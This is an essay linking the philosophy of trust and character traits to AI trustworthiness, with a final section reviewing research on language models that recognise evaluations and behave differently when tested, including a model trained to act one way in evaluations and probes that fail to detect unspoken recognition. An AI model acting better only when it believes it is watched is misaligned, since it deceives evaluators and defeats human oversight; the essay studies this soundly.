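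Testing a person, unlike testing a generator, can damage trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work, but secretly follows him the whole way to make sure. She seems to no longer trust him. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy before. Ann's friend could tell her a false secret to see whether it came back to him. He would learn a good deal, but if Ann found out, she could fairly say that he had stopped trusting her when he tested her.

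### Honest when watched

Nadia works at the till in the hospital shop, under a camera. Over two years and 500 shifts, the takings have always matched the receipts. She is honest because she is afraid of losing her job, and if she thought nobody would find out, she would sometimes take some of the money. Her employer now wants to send her to a summer fair alone with a cash box.

Nadia has a real disposition to handle money honestly when she believes someone is watching. It is based on her fear, and it would show with large and small sums, on good days and bad. But her employer relies on a broader disposition when he hands her the cash box. He has only seen her handle money under a camera, and he assumes that she is disposed to be honest whenever she handles it. A philosopher could also say that the camera mimics the broader disposition. That is correct, but the first description is more useful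 to the employer because it tells him when he can rely on her.

Suppose an employee has worked 500 honest shifts under a camera, and her employer wants to know whether she would be honest unwatched. He could find out by checking for missing money after shifts when she believes no one is watching. He could even use a well-hidden camera, since only a camera she knows about, real or dummy, would keep her honest through fear of being caught. If she recognised the test, she would again think she was being watched, and the same problem arises with AI models that recognise tests. If she would take money on one unwatched shift in five, she would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 14 such shifts without taking any. Fourteen honest shifts that she believed were unwatched would therefore be better evidence of her honesty than the 500 under the camera.

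Many schoolchildren seem to be like Nadia. TIME magazine reported a talk by the researcher Mark May, who had tested 245 children at a public school in Manhattan. Three per cent of them cheated in exams when teachers watched closely, and 80 per cent did when the teachers left the room or paid little attention. If the same children took part both times, at least 77 per cent cheated only when nobody was watching closely.

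If we also assume that everyone who cheated under supervision cheated without it, 20 of every 97 children who were honest under supervision, or about 21 per cent, were also honest without it. A teacher who knew nothing about a child's supervised examinations would put the chance that the child was honest without supervision at 20 per cent, so knowing that the child had been honest under supervision would raise it by less than one percentage point.

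*TIME*'s short account doesn't explain how anyone detected the cheating, but it does say that close supervision made copying practically impossible. Some of the 97 per cent may therefore have wanted to cheat and been unable to, like Ann when her sister talks over her. The camera, by contrast, leaves Nadia able to steal but makes her unwilling to. A child who is merely unable to copy may not have even Nadia's narrow disposition.

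### The situationists

Nadia's honesty depends on a condition that is at least obvious. Situationist philosophers such as John Doris and Gilbert Harman argue that most people's good behaviour depends on their circumstances in ways we seldom notice.

Some of the oldest evidence comes from a 1928 study by Hugh Hartshorne and May, who observed children in a variety of settings where it was tempting to cheat or lie. Darley and Batson (1973) report in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* that a child's honesty in one setting was a poor guide to that child's honesty in another. Suppose that half of a class cheats in a spelling test and half cheats in a party game. If honesty were a single fixed trait, the same children would be honest both times, but if the link were weak, perhaps only 60 of every 100 children who were honest in the test would be honest in the game. Darley and Batson also cite a later article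 in which R. V. Burton reconsidered how general honesty is.

A child who always cheats at games and never in tests is still predictable. Doris therefore distinguishes stability from consistency in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. A trait is stable if it reliably shows itself when similar situations recur, and consistent if it does so across many different situations that call for it, including some that make the behaviour difficult. A robust trait has to be consistent. Situationists conclude that robust traits are rare, but they can accept that people have stable, narrow "local" traits like Nadia's.

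### Seminary students in a hurry

On this question, philosophers most often discuss an experiment by Darley and Batson. In December 1970, they asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare short talks. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help him.

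An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk. He told some students that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they would have a few minutes to spare. On the way they passed a shabbily dressed man who sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning. He was working for the experimenters. The table shows how many students offered him any help, including those who only told someone else about him. The counts are calculated from the percentages and averages that Darley and Batson published.

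| What the student believed about the time | Offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 (63 per cent) |
| On time | 10 of 22 (45 per cent) |
| Late | 1 of 10 (10 per cent) |

The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference. Ten of the 19 students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 6 of the 21 who were to speak about jobs. Several in the Good Samaritan group stepped over the man on their way. Questionnaires about the students' religious attitudes did not predict who would help, but they were related to the kind of help students gave. Those who thought of religion as a continuing search for meaning paid more attention to what the man said he needed. Some others insisted on helping long after he had told them he was all right.

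The groups were small. Only one of the ten late students stopped to help, which is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of the topic, and the students assigned the parable did help more often than the others.

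Each student also walked through the alley only once, so although the experiment can show that hurry reduces the number who help, it cannot show whether a student who helped this man would help in other emergencies. Hartshorne and May compared the same children across situations, so their study is more direct evidence about consistency.

### How the findings have held up

Situationists also rely on experiments in which the circumstances seem too trivial to matter. In one, people who had just found a dime were 22 times as likely as others to help a woman who had dropped some papers. These findings are more disturbing than the seminary experiment, because finding a dime is not a reason to help someone or not to. If such things control what we do, our reasons may have little influence on our actions.

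But Alfano reports that the most troubling effects have replicated poorly or not at all. He mentions the large "Many Labs" collaborations, which repeated experiments on framing and priming. In a priming experiment, researchers expose people to something that may influence them without their noticing, such as a subliminal suggestion of physical coldness meant to make them behave less warmly.

These failures do not settle whether hurry makes people less helpful. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 21 laboratories in 12 countries tested 3,596 people and found no overall effect of time pressure on cooperation in an economic game. That result does not settle the question either, because having to decide quickly is different from being late for an appointment when someone needs help.

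Alfano still accepts that situations matter. He cites research in which eight features of situations accounted for 24 to 74 per cent of the variation in people's behaviour, while personality traits accounted for 3 to 18 per cent. But the eight features include whether there is a job to be done and whether someone can be deceived, which can give people reasons to act, though sometimes bad ones. Nadia's behaviour depends on whether she can deceive her employer, and the late students had a job to do. So the evidence supports the situationists' claim that circumstances matter a great deal, but gives much less support to the idea that our behaviour depends on countless things we would never think of.

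### Did hurry mask compassion?

Someone who believes that compassion is a robust trait can reply that the late students were compassionate but hurry masked it. Darley and Batson's account gives this reply some support. Almost all the hurried students later mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some had apparently not worked this out when they passed him. Others seemed anxious when they arrived. Darley and Batson suggest that these students felt "conflict, rather than callousness", because they were torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter, who was depending on them to be somewhere.

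On Jones's account, a trustworthy person responds to someone who is counting on them. A student's decision to walk on may therefore be evidence that he is trustworthy towards the experimenter, even if it is also evidence against his compassion.

Other critics think the experiments are poor tests of character. In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data but argues that the experimental situations don't adequately test whether someone has a trait. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), Rachana Kamtekar argues that the experiments test for isolated dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, and that traditional virtue ethics conceives of character differently.

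Doris discusses masking through the example of a friendly person whose crippling shyness always prevents them from acting in a friendly way. He grants that such cases may refute the conditional analysis of dispositions, but he is interested in what counts as evidence for a trait. If someone repeatedly fails to act in a friendly way, Doris thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever says the person is still friendly.

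I think Doris is right about this, because an unrestricted appeal to masks makes traits untestable. Suppose that whenever a student walks past someone in need, his defender says that something must have masked his compassion. On the defender's view, the failures are as likely if the student is compassionate as if he isn't, so even a thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged. The manager's thousand successes were useless for the same reason. The defender's claim is as empty as an undefined appeal to "normal conditions". Alfano accuses many defenders of virtue of retreating in this way, and compares them to creationists who look for God in whatever science has not yet explained.

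### Making a claim of masking testable

The defender can make a stronger case by naming the mask and saying how to detect it without waiting to see whether the behaviour fails. He should also predict that the behaviour will appear when the mask is absent, and less often in people who lack the trait. For example, someone who thinks shyness masks a man's friendliness might predict that he will be warm at a dinner with two old friends, where he is not shy. If he is warm there, and unfriendly people at similar dinners are not, that is good evidence for the claim. If he is cold, his defender has to give up the claim or name another mask, and each new mask makes the defence less believable.

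Suppose a compassionate student would help 90 per cent of the time when he has time to spare and 10 per cent when he is late, while an indifferent student would help 10 per cent of the time in either case. Before the walk, we think a particular student is equally likely to be compassionate or indifferent.

| What the student does | Probability that he is compassionate |
|---|---|
| Walks past when late | 0.5 |
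| Stops when late | 0.5 |
| Stops when free | 0.9 |
| Walks past when free | 0.1 |

On these figures, whether a student helps during the walk is strong evidence about his compassion if he has time to spare, but no evidence if he is late. This version of the masking claim is therefore testable, and a defender who accepts it has to count it as evidence against a student's compassion when he has time to help and doesn't.

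The figures would be different for a stronger kind of compassion, one that can overcome hurry. Doris says that good behaviour is better evidence of a trait in what he calls diagnostic situations, where conditions are unfavourable enough that people often behave differently. Most of the students with time to spare helped, but only one of the ten late students did, so his behaviour is much better evidence of this stronger compassion than theirs.

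Hurry works fairly well as a mask that explains the group's results, because Darley and Batson identified it in advance and controlled it, and more students helped when they were not in a hurry. But three of the eight students with time to spare did not help either, so someone who wants to call those three compassionate has to find another mask.

The results also fit the view that the students had only a narrower disposition, to help when they have time. This view may predict the same behaviour in the alley as the view that hurry masks a broader compassion. But hurry may stop compassionate people from helping without hiding other signs that they care. The anxiety some of the late students showed is weak evidence that they cared about the man, since an odd scene in an alley might unsettle anyone. It would be better evidence if they went back to look for him after recording their talks. On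 either view, the man in the doorway can expect little help if everyone who passes him is late for work.

### Trust without robust dispositions

Situationists claim that almost nobody has robust traits. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, D'Cruz (2015) argues that anyone who fully accepted this would have to stop trusting people, because trust requires believing that the other person is capable of dispositions that hold up across different situations.

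In D'Cruz's main example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth has promised her not to eat the last few in the refrigerator. On the way home she buys ice cream in case he eats them. D'Cruz calls this hedging, and he takes it as a sign that Ingrid does not trust Seth to keep his promise. Someone who doubts that people have robust dispositions has reason to hedge all the time. Doris even recommends hedging against oneself. He advises turning down a dinner invitation from a flirtatious colleague, because a person may sincerely value fidelity and still not act on it after drinking wine.

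A situationist could answer that Ingrid can rely on a local trait. Seth has always come through when she was entertaining guests, so she can count on him in that sort of situation without believing anything about his general character. D'Cruz calls this "s-trust". He objects that neither of them knows which situations the local trait covers. Seth may fail because these macaroons are unusually good, or because a guest reminds him of his mother. We can trust a friend to be discreet except when he has been drinking, but D'Cruz thinks we cannot trust someone if any of a long list of odd influences could make him fail and nobody knows what they are.

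His other example shows that a high probability of good behaviour is not enough for trust. Suppose you think that your au pair would neglect your child if her friends came to visit. Her friends live in a distant country, so a visit is no more likely than her having an aneurysm. You would be indignant if she neglected the child for her friends, but not if an aneurysm stopped her from looking after the child. D'Cruz concludes that if you believe she would neglect the child for her friends, you do not trust her, even if you think they will probably never visit. Unlike in Nadia's case, the condition for the au pair's good behaviour nearly always holds. The parents may be safe in relying on her, but she, like Nadia, lacks the broader disposition that trust assumes.

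The macaroon example is less convincing, because some precautions seem compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Carter's example of a parent who trusts a teenager with the car but buys extra insurance. Perhaps the difference is that even a careful driver can have an accident, whereas the ice cream is useful mainly if Seth breaks his promise. But many precautions guard against both accidents and broken promises, and it is hard to say how many a person can take before she stops trusting.

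D'Cruz does not claim to have refuted situationism, since a theory can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. He considers whether situationists could make local traits broader and easier to recognise in advance, which he thinks would be a major revision of their view. If Alfano is right about the replications, the evidence may support that revision. People who know that hurry, temptation and secrecy often affect behaviour can ask how a particular person copes with them, and need not worry equally about whether that person has just found a dime.

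Habitually hedging against people may also make them less trustworthy. D'Cruz points out that the thought "she is counting on me", which is central to Jones's account, loses much of its urgency for someone who knows the other person always has a backup plan. If Seth finds out about the ice cream, he has one less reason to leave the macaroons alone.

### The jokester

Even people who handle their evidence well can trust the wrong person. Hinchman and Westlund describe a case in which you do your best and have no evidence that the other person is untrustworthy, but he exploits your trust anyway. They count your trust as reasonable but unfortunate, and do not think the mere possibility of such cases should make everyone demand proof before trusting. They also discuss a more disturbing case, in which recruiters for extremist groups undermine their target's ability to recognise warning signs.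 It is then hard to say whether the target's trust is reasonable, because she can no longer judge the evidence properly.

Kelp and Simion describe the opposite mistake. A jokester surrounds a person, Ann, who is impeccably trustworthy, with misleading evidence that she is as untrustworthy as anyone could be. For example, he might forge messages in which she passes on her friends' secrets and persuade several colleagues to complain about her. Ann is still as strongly disposed to meet her obligations as before, so on Kelp and Simion's account she is still trustworthy. But they think it would not be permissible for anybody to trust her. They compare this to a belief that is true but not justified. In Jones's terms, trust in Ann would be fitting, but the people around her would have no good reason for it.

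One might object to the word "anybody". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Judith Baker thinks trust can require us to ignore evidence against a friend. Ann's friend might then be right to stand by her, whatever the messages seem to show. D'Cruz is wary of such loyalty because he sees a marked difference between believing someone on incomplete evidence and believing her against the evidence. But Ann's friend may not have to ignore any evidence. He has known her for years, has seen how she acts when keeping a secret is against her interests, and may reasonably suspect a forgery. A new colleague has seen only the messages, so he would be right not to confide in her, even though she would have kept his secret.

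## AI systems: functions, capabilities and behaviour under test

Suppose the hospital buys an AI system that looks for tumours in scans. The radiologists want to know whether it is trustworthy, but most of what we would ask about Ann or Owen seems not to apply to it. The system has made no promises, and it probably does not care about the patients.

Companies and governments usually describe trustworthy AI with a list of properties, such as being safe, just, explainable and transparent. Simion and Kelp object that such a list does not explain why these properties belong on it. It also does not help anyone decide whether to add another property or whether the same list suits a new kind of system.

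### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp think trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, so they have to explain how a machine can have obligations. They start with functions. A human heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should work even though it has no mind, and a heart that beats far too slowly is malfunctioning.

An artefact has a design function if its designer intends it to do something, whether or not it ever succeeds. It can also have an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. For example, knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, this benefited people, and that is part of why knives still exist. When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function.

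For Kelp and Simion, an AI system is trustworthy in a given matter to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions give it. In a later reply to critics, they explain that these obligations apply to a system that is functioning normally in normal conditions. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood when it is beating at a normal rate and connected to arteries and veins.

The main example is a badly designed cancer detector. It works exactly as its design specifies, but it cannot recognise the simplest and most common tumours. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 tumours are of the common kind, and that the detector finds 95 of the 100 rare ones and none of the others. It then succeeds 95 per cent of the time by the standard of its design, which covers only the rare tumours. But people have kept building cancer detectors because earlier ones found tumours, including common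 ones. Judged by that history, the detector is plainly untrustworthy, since it finds only 95 tumours in 1,000.

The example is a problem for one way of extending Hawley's account to AI, which says that a system's design determines its commitments. On that view, the flawed detector would keep all its commitments, and so would a detector whose design made it crash whenever it encountered a common tumour. Hawley also holds that roles bring further commitments, and one might say the same of being a cancer detector. Simion and Kelp reply that these further commitments would have no source, because cancer detectors in general, unlike particular products, have no design.

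Simion and Kelp's own solution needs a history of earlier successes to override the flawed detector's design. If that detector were the first ever built, there would be no such history. They could perhaps say that its designer intended it to find cancer, and that the detailed design served this intention badly. But then the designer's broader intention would explain the verdict in this case without the history.

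Simion and Kelp's account explains why the lists differ between systems. They think a bank's software for assessing mortgage applications probably has an obligation to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know the reason in order to improve their credit. They think a diagnostic system often has no such obligation to patients, because most patients would not understand a complicated diagnosis however much anyone explained it.

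### The YouTube recommender

The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. Suppose it does this perfectly and spreads conspiracy theories in the process. The philosophers Carter and Rune Nyrup object that Simion and Kelp have to call such a system maximally trustworthy, which seems wrong.

Carter presents the problem as a dilemma. The cancer detector has a representational function, meaning it is supposed to get something right about the world. If only representational functions produced the relevant obligations, the recommender would no longer count as trustworthy. But this would also exclude AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful computer code, and we want to call some systems of that kind trustworthy.

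Kelp and Simion let all functions count towards trustworthiness, and accept that the recommender is therefore trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. They say it is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders one. Moral norms may require us to modify the recommender or stop using it, but in their view those norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

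This is consistent, and the company that sells the advertising might find it a fair description. A viewer is likely to find it less helpful. She learns that the recommender is not trustworthy as a guide to the truth. The same is true of a kettle, but people take suggestions from a recommender.

Nyrup's alternative takes account of the recommender's role in her life. He thinks an AI system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern the social practices it takes part in. Kelp and Simion reply that if the practice is recommending watchable videos, the recommender may meet its norms perfectly. If Nyrup requires a social practice to benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable, the recommender may not be taking part in one. They also consider the view that moral norms apply to any machine in a human-like role, but it seems implausible that they apply to the machines that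 have replaced people in factories.

Nyrup could answer the factory comparison by limiting his claim to roles in which people depend on what the system tells them. A machine that stamps out car doors has taken over a worker's movements but not the job of advising anyone, so it would fall outside that claim. Nyrup would still need to say which norms should govern such roles, and that is largely a moral question.

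### Whether functions oblige

Choi doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman and shapes her mind so that she will devote her life to navigating vehicles. She has survived because she navigates well. Choi thinks she has no obligation to navigate, and that the program in a satellite navigation device has none either.

He considers several possible sources of an obligation for the device. If it has a positive attitude towards navigating well, it may be irrational for it not to navigate, but being irrational is not the same as failing in an obligation. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires robots to protect their own existence, and the device might have to navigate well to survive, but this leaves unexplained why it ought to survive. Another possibility is that the device flourishes by exercising its functions, as some philosophers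 say people do by exercising theirs. But that explanation depends on virtues, and Simion and Kelp wanted an account that did not require AI systems to have any.

Kelp and Simion reply that Choi has overstated their claim. A navigation device that nobody installs guides no one, but it violates no obligation because it is not in normal conditions. A device in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but is not functioning.

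This clarifies their view but doesn't answer Choi's example. Even if the woman were healthy, wide awake and sitting beside a lost driver, the bioengineer's plans for her would not oblige her to help. Kelp and Simion could reply that "should" has a weaker sense, in which hearts should pump blood and the woman should navigate, and that only this sense matters for machines. That would be enough to call the cancer detector defective, but it is less clear that it would entitle anyone to feel betrayed by the detector.

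### Goodwill and networks

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that trustworthiness requires goodwill, so current AI can only be reliable. But she thinks people can trust the whole network around an AI system, including its designers, the companies involved and legal institutions, as long as the technology is reliable and the other parties are trustworthy. Similarly, the hospital manager trusted the maintenance firm but only relied on her generator.

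Song also objects that, on Simion and Kelp's account, AI systems could betray us. Kelp and Simion are not sure that this is absurd. They distinguish expecting something because it usually happens from expecting it because a norm requires it. We may expect a colleague to bring too much lunch because they always do, but no norm requires it. Norms do govern how an AI system should work, so we can have the second kind of expectation about it, and Kelp and Simion suggest that betrayal may involve no more than violating such an expectation.

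On Song's view, trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and machines cannot betray us. Kelp and Simion object that people who say they trust their new, well-maintained car would then be mistaken about their own attitude. They also point out that AI systems are better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and that patients who do not trust these systems may refuse to rely on them. One could answer that these patients need good evidence that the systems are accurate, whether or not we call the resulting attitude trust.

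Kelp and Simion have two objections to trusting networks. The first is that it is no easier to see how a network could betray us than how an AI system could. The second, which seems more serious, is that a network can treat some group unjustly even if everyone in it has good will and every device is reliable. For example, each clinic might have an accurate detector and kind doctors, but the clinics might all be in rich districts. Every part of this network would meet Song's conditions, yet people in poor districts would have little reason to trust it.

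### What a model can do

On all these accounts, the hospital still faces the practical question of what a system would do if someone used it. This is hard to answer for large language models, which produce text in response to text, because a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change the response.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions under which, across a range of suitable questions, the model reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. These conditions include the wording of the request and the procedure for choosing each next word.

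Trying in this sense does not require a will. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is trying to do something by changing the request. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it was trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the request is for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told it to answer 57 to everything, its answer to 23 + 34 would still be correct, but it would also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it would not have been trying to add.

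The condition about trying is meant to exclude accidental success. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries only because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. BERT, an early language model, was a similar case. It did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as checking how many words the statements shared, and did worse when the shortcuts gave wrong answers. The shortcuts mimicked an ability to recognise when one statement follows from another, in the terms used for the generator, though Harding and Sharadin do not use those terms here.

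A poor test can also hide a model's ability. Suppose the hospital asks two models to convert 200 drug doses from one unit to another. With the first wording of the request, model A often advises the user to ask a pharmacist instead of converting the dose, while model B always tries to convert it.

| | Model A, first wording | Model A, second wording | Model B, either wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 80 | 190 | 200 |
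| Correct answers | 76 | 180 | 76 |
| Correct, out of 200 questions | 38 per cent | 90 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Correct, out of attempts | 95 per cent | About 95 per cent | 38 per cent |

The two models get the same score on the first wording. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the outputs that were not attempts, which shows that model A can convert doses but that the first wording often failed to bring out this ability. If model B does no better under any other conditions, it lacks the ability. Since nobody can try every wording, we can usually be more confident that a model has a capability than that it lacks one.

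Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that discarding outputs risks leaving too few to judge a model by. If model A had attempted only three conversions, three correct answers would be little evidence of its ability. Their test for trying is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the request ought to change the output.

### Capability and tendency

Companies often place a filter between a model and its users to block harmful text. Harding and Sharadin say that if the filter were perfect, the model would keep its general ability to produce such text but would lack the ability in that setting, because the filter would *mask* it. They use the term here as philosophers of dispositions do. They treat the filter as outside the model, just as we treated the technician as outside the cheaper steriliser, and they say that the model and filter together would lack the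 ability.

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which responses are better. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly leaves a model's abilities alone and changes how often it tries to use them. After training, for instance, a model may produce hate speech far less often but still be able to produce it. They recommend that evaluators who care about what a model will do also measure how likely it is to try.

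Measures of capability and of behaviour can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model tries to write a convincing fraudulent letter in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In 100,000 conversations it produces about 95 such letters. Another model tries in half of its conversations but succeeds only 2 per cent of the time. It produces about 1,000 letters, roughly ten times as many, although it is much less capable of fraud.

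Conditional analyses of ability face a familiar objection. Suppose training works perfectly, so that nothing could ever make a model try to produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They suggest a possible amendment, on which a model has an ability only if it could practically try to do something that would typically result in success. They measure what a model could practically try by how probable the relevant outputs are.

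### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests often measure a tendency, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. The results are useful only if the model behaves in much the same way outside the test. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, and researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

How common evaluation awareness appears to be depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's results from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

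| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5 per cent | 45.5 per cent |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would conclude that recognition had fallen by about four fifths. Donnelly and colleagues therefore treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on recognition. Asking the model afterwards has a different weakness, because the question may prompt it to notice signs of a test that had not influenced its earlier response.

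A model may also suspect a test when there isn't one. Donnelly and colleagues examined the reasoning that the model Qwen3.5-27B writes before it answers. It wrote that the user might be evaluating it in 14 per cent of its responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 9.5 per cent of its responses to WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users. Some of those users may have been testing the model, so some of its suspicions may have been correct. Even so, the 14 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the WildChat figure.

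In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that models recognise tests, using six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They used a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. At each model's best layer, the probe rated a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But when the models answered 1,000 questions three times each, at least 93.9 per cent of every model's responses contained no sign that it recognised a test. The probe's score for a question also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

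The probe may have detected a difference in style rather than the model's recognition that it was being tested. Test questions tend to be tidier than real conversations, and a model could represent that difference without representing that anyone is testing it. Heidari and colleagues checked that randomly chosen measurements did not separate the two groups in the same way, but this check does not rule out the style explanation.

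Some evidence suggests that training increases recognition of tests. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Heidari and colleagues found some sign of recognition in 0.9 per cent of responses before fine-tuning, 3.4 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning, and 6.1 per cent after the final stage, which trains the model to reason. The smaller Olmo 3 model showed no rise in the later stages. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a marked increase in the larger model after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

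According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Does recognition cause better behaviour?

If a model refuses more often when it mentions a test, recognising the test may not be the cause. An obviously dangerous request might make the model more likely both to refuse and to suspect a test. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and see whether its behaviour changes too.

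Several studies have edited models' reasoning to test whether remarks about evaluation affect behaviour, with mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues report that in 2025 Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed such remarks in a model's reasoning, which changed how often the model acted covertly. They also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of several open models.

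Recognising a test can make a model more or less cautious. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises a safety test, or comply because it takes the task to be hypothetical and without consequences. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests?* reports that when researchers adjusted the internal activity of a model called QwQ towards test awareness, its compliance with realistic harmful requests rose from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent.

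A model's behaviour also seems to depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that another model, Qwen3-32B, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. This comparison alone does not show that the remarks caused the difference.

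Feng and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate the possible causes. They identified internal units that behaved differently when a model wrote about being tested, and held those units at their usual values for the rest of the model's reasoning. This reduced the share of responses that mentioned tests from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and the test, to at most 1.4 per cent.

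In QwQ-32B, refusals fell as well, but this does not show that the model had been refusing because it recognised the tests. Refusals also fell in responses that did not mention a test, and written remarks about tests accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the units' output that was linked to refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, although the model still rarely mentioned tests.

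So the same units contribute to both recognition and refusal, and an intervention on one can directly affect the other. This may help explain why one study of QwQ found more compliance after increasing test awareness, while the other found fewer refusals after reducing it. The two studies also used different interventions and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Feng and colleagues' division of the effect comes from a single model, and recognition that the model never put into words may still have contributed.

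### Describing the results as dispositions

Apart from Harding and Sharadin's remark about masking, these sources do not describe their results in terms of masks, finks and mimics, so the descriptions that follow are interpretations.

Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at identifying evaluations when asked, but less inclined to mention them unprompted. This fits the distinction between a capability and a tendency to use it. These results do not show that the model was disposed to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation.

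Clearer evidence of such a disposition comes from a model that researchers built to have it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code during evaluations. The model added these notes more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and the researchers could make it behave during an evaluation as it would in ordinary use by adjusting its internal activity. The model seems to have a real but narrow disposition whose stimulus includes signs of an evaluation, much as Nadia's honesty depends on her belief that someone is watching. The study shows that a model can have such a disposition, but not that models develop one without such training.

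When QwQ complied more because of test awareness, the awareness may have masked a disposition to refuse real requests. A safety test would then make the model look less safe than it is. This interpretation requires evidence that the model would refuse a request it took to be real, and that the adjustment affected little besides its awareness of the test. Without that evidence, the adjustment could equally have weakened the disposition to refuse.

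Feng and colleagues' result shows why the second possibility matters. An evaluator might suppress a model's awareness of the test, hoping to remove a mimic, as the electrician did when he disconnected the hidden motor. But if the suppressed units also help to produce refusals, the intervention removes part of the causal basis of refusal just when the evaluator makes a harmful request. It then works more like a reverse-cycle fink, or like an electrician who cuts the generator's starter cable along with the motor's. The evaluator would see fewer refusals and could wrongly conclude that the model had refused only because it recognised the test.

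One could instead compare an unaltered model's behaviour in tests that it recognises with its behaviour in tests that it does not. That requires a way to detect recognition when the model does not mention it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the internal signs of recognising a situation from those of choosing how to act in it, and finds evidence that a model can act on recognition without mentioning it correspondingly more often. Donnelly and colleagues checked whether existing methods could detect such unspoken recognition. They trained a model to mark its final answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and tried to predict the mark from its earlier internal activity. None of the three kinds of method they tried predicted the mark reliably, even though this model relied on fairly obvious signs of a test.
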